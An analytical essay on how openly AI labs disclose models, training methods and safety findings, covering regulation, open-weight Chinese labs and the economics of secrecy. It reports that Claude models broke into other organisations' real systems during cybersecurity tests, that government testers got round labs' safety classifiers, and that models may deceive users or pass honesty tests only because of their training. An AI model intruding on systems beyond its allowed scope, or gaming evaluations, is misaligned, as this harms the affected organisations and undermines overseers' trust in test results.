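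Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removed secret details and let evaluators disclose when the cuts were large.

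A lab's right to approve an evaluator's report can affect the report even if the lab never uses that right, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back may leave out a criticism. Outsiders can't easily check for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that labs usually grant access to private information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that labs can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The paper proposes treating evaluators more like financial auditors. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

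### Admitting to security incidents

Anthropic sometimes publishes facts that damage its reputation. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

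In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

This is a weaker example of openness that harms a lab's reputation than it first appears, because the facts might well have come out anyway. Anthropic had notified the affected organisations, any of which could have made the matter public, and METR was about to receive the transcripts. The larger search is better evidence of good faith, because Anthropic might have found something that nobody else would have discovered.

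Anthropic was less careful in explaining what the incidents meant. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company said the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration mistake and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, this was one of the complaints made by Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

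### Withholding for security

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or explain their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

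They had told the US government before they told the public. The Record reported, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that the United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Both companies set an earlier date, the first half of 2027, for their own switch to the newer standards, which suggests they took the danger seriously.

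We would expect labs that worry about misuse to warn the people who can reduce a danger. Both labs had found weaknesses, so neither had much of a lead over the other to lose by cooperating. But a lab worried only about competition would have had no reason to tell the government first.

Labs have shared sensitive safety information privately before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the results to strengthen their defences. The testers needed to see the classifiers to provide this help. The committee in Parliament could not have helped Anthropic in the same way with its research metrics. A lab may therefore share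 secrets with a government if it gets something useful in return, but refuse if it would only be scrutinised.

### What the law makes labs disclose

If a law requires a lab to publish something, its publication isn't evidence of what the lab would have chosen. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now cover several of the safety documents that labs once released voluntarily. Signing the European code is voluntary, but it is a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act.

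| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the framework and of reports on each model, where they help to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Government only | Summaries of the risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months | The full framework and reports, and technical details such as model size and training compute on request |
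| What a company may remove from public versions | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

A safety framework explains how a company will identify serious risks and what it will do about them. Under SB 53, a company that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and must keep the full text for five years.

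A company can meet these requirements without committing itself to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practice of all twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development.

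SB 53 may even encourage such vagueness, because it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and a company can reduce that risk by promising less. The law doesn't explain why companies began publishing frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI released their first ones in 2023 and others followed after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, before SB 53 existed. Its effect should appear in later revisions, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear explanation.

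The companies still have choices within these rules. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies which facts a company must disclose about its internal use of AI. Anything a lab discloses beyond the minimum is therefore voluntary, even though the document itself is compulsory. The rules also allow redactions but don't require them, so a lab's redactions are better evidence of what it wants to protect than the rest of the document is of what it wants to share.

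Signing the European code was also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and Meta refused. xAI followed the usual pattern of selective publication by signing only the chapter on safety and security and leaving out the chapters on transparency and copyright, which deal with technical documentation and training data.

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version when supporting AI regulation was politically risky. This is some evidence that Anthropic wanted more disclosure across the industry. But it had published its own framework before the law existed, so requiring every large lab to publish one burdened Anthropic less than competitors that had disclosed less.

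## Why do labs in different positions choose different degrees of openness?

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many layers GPT-6 Astra has, while DeepSeek has disclosed that its V4-Pro model has 61, along with most of the other dimensions of its design. If the loss from disclosing such a number depended only on the technology, the two companies would make the same choice. At least part of it must therefore depend on the company, and comparing companies in different positions may show which part.

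### What DeepSeek and Moonshot publish

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the technical report on two models whose weights anyone can download, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. Each layer has one expert that every token uses and 384 others, of which the model uses six per token.

The report also explains how V4-Pro reduces the computation and memory needed for long texts. Some layers merge every 4 cached tokens into one entry, leaving about 250,000 entries for a million-token text, and use only the 1,024 most relevant. Other layers merge every 128 tokens, leaving about 7,800 entries, and use them all. DeepSeek reports that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

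DeepSeek also discloses much of its training method, including the optimiser settings, the learning rate (which falls from $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$), and the stages by which it lengthened the training texts from 4,000 tokens to a million. After this initial training, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

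DeepSeek even published two fixes for sudden jumps in the loss, which can ruin an expensive run. One lets the model choose experts using slightly older weights. This slows training by about 20%, so the system switches it on only after a jump. The other caps certain values inside the network at 10. DeepSeek credits the cap to OpenAI, which had used it in gpt-oss, and says it doesn't fully understand why these fixes work. The cap takes very little code, like the secrets that Amodei valued at $100 million, though nobody has estimated what this one is worth.

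DeepSeek has sometimes published costs as well. It put the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. For V4-Pro, readers can estimate the compute from the published figures. At six operations per active parameter per token, 33 trillion tokens take

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This figure excludes some of the work, such as the later reinforcement learning, but it is less than a tenth of the $10^{26}$ FLOP that the largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded.

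DeepSeek is much less open about data. It lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents among its sources but doesn't give their proportions. In its model card, DeepSeek divides the data for the main training run into public and licensed material, which is about as much detail as Anthropic gives when it calls its training data a "proprietary mix".

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, follows a similar pattern. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model and an improved optimiser, MuonClip, which let Moonshot train the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the loss. Moonshot and DeepSeek compete directly, but each has helped the other. Moonshot built K2 on an architecture very close to that of DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek later trained V4 with Muon, the optimiser that Moonshot had helped to prove at large scale.

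In July 2026 Moonshot announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post, names the new designs for attention and for passing information between layers, but says only that the training and data recipes were "refined". A 47-page technical report followed. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of independent research notes on that report, Moonshot also released six code repositories, including its attention software and the system in which the model practised using a computer during reinforcement learning. A rival could use these components but would still need the training data and a way to put everything together.

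Moonshot also withholds the weights of its newest models for a short time after it starts selling them. It began selling K3 on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. K3.1 Pro went on sale on October 23, and Moonshot released the weights on November 4.

### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund. In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he argued that publishing papers and releasing models "do not cost us anything". He said secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate, and that openness helped attract innovative people because engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work.

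Liang also said in the interview that copying a technology takes time and money. If so, DeepSeek must give up some of its advantage when it publishes a paper that saves a rival time and money. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, had already used the training setup from one of DeepSeek's papers for his own models.

Liang gave investors a more careful argument in May 2026, and a transcript of the meeting leaked in July. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warned that software had produced the transcript and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. But *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the contents.

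According to their account, DeepSeek prices its paid service so that new servers pay for themselves in ten months, which Liang described as roughly a sixfold profit. (A server that pays for itself every ten months does so six times in five years, which may be how he got the figure.) Suppose running the model costs DeepSeek $c$ per million tokens and it charges $mc$. Another company can download the same weights and run them at a cost of $kc$. It can undercut DeepSeek only if

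$$k < m$$

In Liang's example, running the model costs a rival 20 times what it costs DeepSeek ($k = 20$). If DeepSeek charged 100 times its own cost, the rival could charge 50 times DeepSeek's cost and still make a large profit. If DeepSeek charges 6 times its cost, the rival loses money at any price low enough to win customers. Openness is therefore harmless to a company that accepts a modest margin and can run the model much more cheaply than anyone else.

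The weak point is $k$. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reports that Liang told investors few companies are willing or able to organise the work needed to match DeepSeek's costs. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods for running models cheaply, which should lower $k$. Liang was also trying to raise money, and investors would worry about a company that gives its product away.

Liang Wenfeng answered the worry that rivals would copy DeepSeek's research by arguing that start-ups lack the resources or the will to do frontier research and that large companies struggle to organise it. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) quotes him calling openness the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. In terms of the earlier model, he thinks $p$ is small because few rivals can use what DeepSeek publishes. Moonshot's success with a DeepSeek-style architecture suggests that he may be too confident.

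Liang called team stability the one thing he couldn't compromise on, and said that openness gave employees a sense of achievement. DeepSeek's employees received share options only with the 2026 funding round, which he said had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving. If openness was partly a substitute for shares, DeepSeek now needs it less. Its next few releases should show whether it becomes less open as a result.

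DeepSeek is much less open about its business than about its models. One investor told 刘 that his firm had declined to invest because DeepSeek disclosed too little about its commercial plans. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. DeepSeek's secrecy about its business helps explain why it scored only 32 on the Transparency Index, which also covers business practices, despite its detailed technical reports.

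The leaked transcript also suggests why DeepSeek withholds data. In Momentum Works' translation, Liang told investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to label high-quality data on an American scale, and that half of its core researchers were working on labelling. The company publishes an architecture that it can improve on in the next model, but keeps the data those researchers are making by hand. Copyright could also explain why DeepSeek doesn't disclose which web pages and books it uses, but it less easily explains why the company withholds data its own staff created.

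### Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon

In July 2024, when Meta still released the weights of its best models, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an open letter that the company could do this because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. A year later he wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In 2026, Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private.

Meta still made most of its money from advertising, so Zuckerberg's commercial argument for openness still applied. Meta's technical position had, if anything, become worse. When Llama 3.1 405B was released, it was only 71 days behind the best closed models. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Meta's newer Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The management of Meta's AI work had clearly changed, as Zuckerberg had handed the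 work to a new and very expensive team in 2025. This fits the earlier suggestion that habits of openness change suddenly when new leaders arrive.

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open ones, has had a fairly stable policy: it releases many smaller models, which attract developers, and sells access to the largest through its cloud business. It withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, and did the same when it launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026. Alibaba claimed that Qwen4-Max rivalled models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

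Mistral, a French company, became known for open weights in 2023 and then kept some of its commercial models closed. In 2024 Liang's interviewer cited it, along with OpenAI, as a company that had given up openness. Mistral has since returned to releasing large models, including the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026. Yet its Transparency Index score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, partly because the questions were harder. Mistral may also be giving customers only the part they would pay for, since those who want to run a model on their own machines need the weights but can manage without the training recipe.

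Amazon moved towards openness on December 1, 2026, when it released the weights of Ergo and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Its earlier Nova models were closed, even though they also trailed the leaders. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, from The Rundown AI, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon rents out computers, so it can earn money when customers run Ergo even if they pay nothing for the model. That was also true when it kept Nova closed, so it doesn't explain why Amazon changed its approach.

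### Do followers publish and leaders withhold?

A common explanation is that followers publish and leaders withhold. A leader's model contains things that rivals lack, so $p$ is high, and the leader can charge a premium that it would lose if they caught up, so $g$ is high too. Both are lower for a follower. A follower may also gain more from publishing, because customers have little reason to try the fourth-best closed model but might try the best one they can download.

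In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index that stays comparable over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

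A model's lag grows by a day every day, so K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Labs may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other estimates are mostly larger. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of 4 months since January 2026. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro was 3 to 6 months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, so training on similar questions may account for some of open models' public scores. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months over the whole history of open models.

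As long as the company with the best model keeps it closed, the best open model has to be behind, whatever other companies do. So none of this shows that being behind makes a company open. A better test is whether the companies that are behind make similar choices about openness.

| Company | Distance from the leader in late 2026 | Weights of its flagship | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
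| Anthropic | Leads | Withheld | Access to its models |
| Moonshot | 93 days | Released after 12 days | Access to its models |
| DeepSeek | At least 93 days | Released | Access to its models |
| Mistral | At least 93 days | Released | Access and services for businesses |
| Amazon | 177 days | Released | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Alibaba | Says it rivals the leaders | Withheld | Online shopping and cloud computing |
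| Meta | Well behind | Withheld | Advertising |
| ByteDance | Behind | Withheld | Advertising and consumer apps |

(The figures for DeepSeek and Mistral follow from Raschka's finding that K3.1 Pro was the best open model, since a lower score means a longer lag.)

Companies that are behind differ in how open they are. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has generally kept its main Doubao language models closed. Its managers told staff in August that these models had fallen further behind the best foreign ones, according to Caixin Global (2026). Meta is behind both Anthropic and Moonshot, and it has become more secretive. So the explanation fits the leaders in the table, none of which gives its best model away, but falling behind doesn't reliably lead a company to open up.

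Even leading labs have sometimes published their best work. Google was ahead in machine translation when it published the Transformer in 2017, but it wasn't yet selling a product that the paper would help competitors copy.

Moonshot comes closest to being an open leader. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Moonshot still released the weights twelve days later. It may have expected new closed models to overtake K3.1 Pro within weeks, as Fable 5.2 did, in which case waiting longer would have gained Moonshot little.

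A follower can also have something to teach a leader. DeepSeek has far less compute than Anthropic, so it has had to work harder on efficiency. It published a method that reduces the cache by 90%, even though a company with ten times as many chips could gain a great deal from it. DeepSeek probably loses little when Anthropic's models get cheaper to run, because the two companies mostly serve different customers. It has more reason to worry about Moonshot and Alibaba, which compete with it at home, and being behind Anthropic does not protect it from them.

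Liang seems to think that some companies' positions influence how open they are. He told investors that Zhipu, another Chinese lab with open models, gave the impression of having been forced into openness, whereas DeepSeek had always intended it. He was talking about a competitor, so this is weak evidence about Zhipu. He also said that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably stay open and that it wouldn't keep a better one for itself, a claim that would be tested if DeepSeek took the lead.

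### Chips, the state, research culture and paid services

Chinese labs have trouble buying advanced chips because of American export controls. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American labs had. A company this short of chips can't serve everyone who wants its model, so it loses little if another company serves the rest. DeepSeek first set a high price for V4 because it feared too much demand, and later cut the price to a quarter of the original. But Alibaba and ByteDance keep their flagship models closed despite facing the same export controls. Amazon and Mistral release theirs, even though the controls don't apply to them. Chip limits may be a better explanation for why Chinese labs do so much research on efficiency than for why some of them publish it.

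The Chinese government has encouraged open models, and the Beijing Municipal Government advertised Kimi K3 as the world's largest open model. But the national government has put little money into DeepSeek. Sinocism (2026) reports that the national AI fund contributed 1 billion yuan to a round of more than 50 billion, or about 2%, while Liang put in 20 billion himself. He told investors that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it got into trouble. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, since the Communist Party has plenty of power over companies it doesn't fund. Still, Alibaba could hardly have launched Qwen4-Max as it did if the state required openness.

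National research culture has a similar problem as an explanation, because Chinese companies differ so much from one another. Liang also saw DeepSeek's publishing as a break with the culture of copying he knew. In 2024 he said that Chinese technology companies had spent thirty years using other people's inventions, and that he wanted China to contribute its own.

The size of a lab's paid service explains the contrast between DeepSeek and Anthropic better than any of these factors. Liang spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, while Anthropic needs its customers to cover a compute bill of billions of dollars. But this explanation doesn't fit Moonshot, which also depends on selling access and charges as much for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol. It doesn't fit Meta either, which sells little access to its models but has closed them anyway, perhaps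 because it wants its apps to have an assistant that competitors' apps can't offer.

Openness may not stay cheap for DeepSeek. By Liang's reasoning, it costs the company little only while DeepSeek's prices stay below what another company would spend to run the same model. Liang told investors that doubling the price would hardly reduce demand, so DeepSeek is giving up profit it could easily take. He can choose to do that while he controls the company. Outside shareholders might prefer the higher price, and at that price releasing the weights would start to cost DeepSeek money.

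## Does the pattern show that secrecy costs alignment research more?

According to the asymmetry claim, secrecy slows alignment research more than capabilities research. What labs publish seems to support it:

1. Frontier labs publish much of their alignment work and withhold most of the capabilities work that rivals could use.
2. They do both kinds of research, so they know better than outsiders what secrecy costs each.
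3. Their choices therefore show that they think secrecy costs alignment research more.
4. They are probably right.

The first two steps are roughly true, despite exceptions such as Meta's paper on reinforcement learning and the safety paper that Google DeepMind reportedly blocked. But the third doesn't follow from them. A lab publishes when it expects to gain more than it loses, so if alignment findings have little competitive value, it will publish them however much or little they help other researchers.

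In this made-up example, the last two columns give two possibilities for how much secrecy would harm other people's work in the same field:

| | Lab's gain from publishing | Lab's loss from publishing | Harm from secrecy, case A | Harm from secrecy, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment finding | 3 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Training recipe | 3 | 40 | 10 | 80 |

The lab publishes the alignment finding and withholds the recipe in both cases. Secrecy would harm alignment research more than capabilities research in case A, and the reverse is true in case B. Someone who sees only the lab's choices therefore can't tell which case is real.

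The argument is also based on the wrong documents, since published alignment papers don't slow anyone's research. If secrecy is hurting alignment research, most of the harm probably comes from the training recipes and data mixtures that labs withhold, so the amount of harm depends on how much alignment researchers need to know about them.

### What capabilities research takes from open science

The opposing argument is that capabilities research needs openness too. Labs still publish some of it, read what their competitors and universities publish, and hire people who learned the subject from open papers. If their progress depends on this openness, secrecy across the field would badly slow capabilities research.

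The history of the field supports this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much each major innovation had reduced the compute needed to train a language model. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, a leading kind of recurrent network before the Transformer. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

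Extrapolating to the much larger models of 2023, they put the total gain in efficiency since 2012 at 3,360-fold. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data contributed 3.7. Because the gains multiply, the right way to calculate their share is with logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln(3360)} \approx 0.88$$

Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the estimated progress, and Google and DeepMind published both.

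However, Gundlach and colleagues could only test innovations they knew about, so their list couldn't include methods that labs had kept secret. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain, about 6.5 times theirs. Secret methods might explain part of the difference, but so might better data or errors in the extrapolation. Their analysis also stops at 2023, the year of OpenAI's GPT-4 report. If progress comes from a few big ideas, the effect of secrecy on capabilities will depend heavily on whether the next one becomes public.

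*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used more recent models to try to separate shared progress from company advantages. It compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated how much of each score came from training compute, the period of release, the company and the individual model.

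By the end of the study, a typical developer needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than at the start. Some companies also had large advantages of their own. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. For the smallest models that could reach a modest score, shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to the improvement. Among the best models, shared progress contributed more than twice as much as company advantages, but growth in compute contributed far more than either.

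Progress shared across labs may still be unpublished. If five labs separately discover the same trick and all keep it secret, the trick will look shared in this analysis. A company's advantage may also come from using published methods unusually well rather than from secret ones.

The estimates are also least precise for the labs that matter most here. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside guesses about the compute of many closed models, and their margins of error for OpenAI and Anthropic are so wide that the two labs may have no advantage over small developers.

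Nearly all the shared progress had happened by the middle of the study period, which might be a sign of growing secrecy. Models released between October 2023 and June 2024 were already about 7.8 times as efficient as the earliest ones, and later models were no more efficient. We would expect this if useful ideas had stopped spreading. But the estimates are rough, and the study left out reasoning models, which labs were starting to work on at the time.

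Better data may have contributed more to capabilities progress than better methods. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested public training recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 on public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that the datasets had made more difference than the recipes. This progress still came from open work. But frontier labs also pay for data that nobody else can use. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) estimates that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big labs. The more progress comes from such data, the less capabilities research depends on open science.

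None of these numbers is very reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

The methods that leading labs have disclosed borrow heavily from published work. OpenAI's gpt-oss models used FlashAttention and YaRN, for example, and Meta's reinforcement learning recipe uses a loss function from MiniMax. But these examples may overstate how much labs borrow, because a lab is more willing to describe a model if its rivals already know the methods.

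Labs may depend on universities more for people than for papers. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) studied companies in general and found that university-trained people helped them innovate, while advances in abstract knowledge had little or no effect by themselves. If AI is similar, secrecy might take years to do its full damage to capabilities research, because students would only gradually learn less about how companies build the best models. Labs would then have to teach new employees more themselves.

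### Free riding

A lab can read everyone else's papers without publishing its own, which economists call free riding. Suppose each of five labs has a finding, and by publishing it the lab would lose 4 units of value and each of the other labs would gain 2.

| | The other four publish | The other four withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The lab publishes | 4 | −4 |
| The lab withholds | 8 | 0 |

The lab is better off by 4 if it withholds, whatever the others do. But if all five withhold, each ends up with 0 instead of 4. Each lab counts only the effect of its own decision, so it may withhold even if it thinks secrecy does harm. Outsiders also lose, which none of the labs counts, so the total loss is even larger.

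This example assumes that labs benefit when everyone makes progress. If a lab cares only about its lead, helping a rival is a loss even when the rival helps in return. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a tenfold gap in compute between two labs remains tenfold if both benefit equally from a new method. Labs in such a race might not regret a general slowdown, although it might disappoint their customers.

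A lab loses little by publishing an alignment paper, so it has less reason to free ride by withholding its own alignment work and using other people's. The labs' choices therefore probably understate the cost of secrecy more for capabilities research than for alignment research, which is another reason not to read them as support for the claim that secrecy harms alignment research more.

Evidence from other industries suggests that companies do less science when their rivals use it. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, studied 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They matched about 800,000 scientific papers by the companies' staff to the patents that cited them. They took each citation as a sign that the patent's owner, whether the company itself or a rival, had used the research. They gave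 rivals' citations more weight the more the two companies' markets overlapped.

A company in a promising field may both publish more and attract more citations from rivals, which would hide any harm from those citations. To correct for this, the researchers used differences in research tax credits, which affect how much rivals invent but are unrelated to the quality of the company's own science. They found that a 10% increase in rivals' citations went with about 1.4% fewer papers from the company. About 0.64 extra citations from the company's own patents would offset one from a rival.

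The study also found that companies benefited from using their rivals' science. Those whose patents cited more of their rivals' papers obtained more patents for the same research spending.

Over the whole period, papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60%, while rivals' use of corporate science rose by about 350%. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer calculate that the rise could explain about half of the decline in papers. They seem to have multiplied the percentage effect by the full 350%, which exaggerates the result for such a large change. If each 10% increase has the same proportional effect, the fall is

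$$1 - 4.5^{-0.146} \approx 0.20$$

or 20%, which is about a third of the decline.

The researchers don't claim to have proved cause and effect. They also measured research by counting papers, so a company that kept doing science but stopped publishing it would look like one that had cut its research. This matters for AI labs, which could easily be doing more research than ever while publishing less.

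### The short run and the long run

If AI progress is dangerous, slowing capabilities research might make people safer. Bostrom therefore reached different conclusions about openness in the short run and the long run.

He thought openness would spread existing methods to more people in the short run, though the effect would be small because so much was already public in 2017. Over a longer period, a rule that forced every company to be open could reduce investment, because companies would profit less from their ideas, but it could also keep them from duplicating each other's work. He couldn't say which effect would be larger, but guessed that a single lab choosing to be more open would speed up progress. He considered faster progress beneficial on balance in the short and medium term.

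His main long-run worry was that openness would make the race closer. Suppose a lab needs six months to add a safety mechanism to a finished system. A lab with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead must either skip the mechanism or let a competitor overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. So publishing a training recipe could help alignment researchers and still make AI more dangerous, by leaving labs too little time to use the researchers' findings. Even if the asymmetry claim is true, it doesn't follow that labs should publish their recipes.

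Outside experts who can't see an AI system can't help make it safer or more capable, but Bostrom's paper also suggests two reasons why secrecy might hurt safety more than capability. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily, because capability is easier to test objectively, and outsiders could correct this bias. Outsiders might also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it and they have less to gain from a better product. Bostrom offered these reasons as speculations, and added that if the developers were unusually altruistic, outsiders might make them less focused on safety.

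One compromise is for labs to be open about only some things. A response to Bostrom from the Future of Life Institute distinguishes technical information, such as data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. Bostrom favoured openness about goals and safety techniques. But some alignment researchers need training details, which are technical information.

### What outside alignment researchers can't find out

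Suppose an outside researcher tests whether a model lies to its users, and the model passes. It may be generally honest, or its training may have included similar tests. Before the test, the researcher considers these explanations equally likely, and expects a generally honest model to pass 95% of the time and a model trained on similar tests to pass 99% of the time. The odds are now 95 to 99, so the researcher has learned almost nothing about which explanation is right. A test unlike anything in the training would be more informative, but is hard to design without knowing what the training contained.

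This is part of the larger question of how well models apply what they have learned to new situations. A commenter on the forum post *We run out of data in 2028-2031* notes that this is hard to say because companies disclose little about their training data.

A review cited by Casper and colleagues found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured a model's general ability. Published test scores are therefore a poor substitute for knowing how a company trained its model.

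The safety papers that labs release make up for some of this. For example, Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text work on open models, so outsiders can use and improve them without knowing how Claude was trained. But someone who wants to know why Claude behaves as it does needs to know what its training rewarded, and that isn't in an interpretability paper.

Open models can help with this too. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of their training method, and the best open model was only about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. A university team can also train a small model with and without a certain kind of data and compare the results. If the model flatters its users only when the data is included, the team has learned something about what causes flattery, but it still won't know whether GPT-6 Astra flatters people for the same reason.

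Some of the harm that secrecy does to alignment research may be avoidable, because a lab can say whether its training included a certain kind of test without revealing how it combined everything else. When OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra to explain how training related to its honeypot test, the clarification helped outsiders interpret the result but didn't reveal the training recipe.

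Access to the models themselves may get worse. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that could do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping the models internal was competitive advantage. The sample is small, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. But if the researchers who expected internal use are right, outsiders won't be able to test the most capable models, let alone find out how a lab trained them.

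### Who can afford to rediscover a secret

The claim that secrecy hurts alignment research more is most convincing when applied to the cost of repeating withheld experiments. Meta's study of reinforcement learning used about $1.6 million of computing. If Meta had withheld the results, Anthropic could have repeated the experiments for about 0.03% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but few university groups could have afforded them. The same secret might delay a competitor by a few weeks and stop an outside alignment researcher completely.

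Outsiders may catch up eventually. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets will still approach the frontier in the long run, provided shared progress in methods doesn't stop entirely. But catching up late is less useful to alignment researchers than to someone who wants a cheap model. If it takes researchers three years to work out why a model deceives people, millions of people may have used it by then.

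The best argument that secrecy hurts capabilities research more is that capabilities researchers face far more secrets. Repeating one study is cheap for Anthropic, but repeating all of its competitors' unpublished research would be very expensive, and each competitor would have to do the same. Alignment research loses less to this duplication because labs publish so much of it. Many alignment researchers also work inside labs, where they may be able to see the training recipe for the model they are studying.

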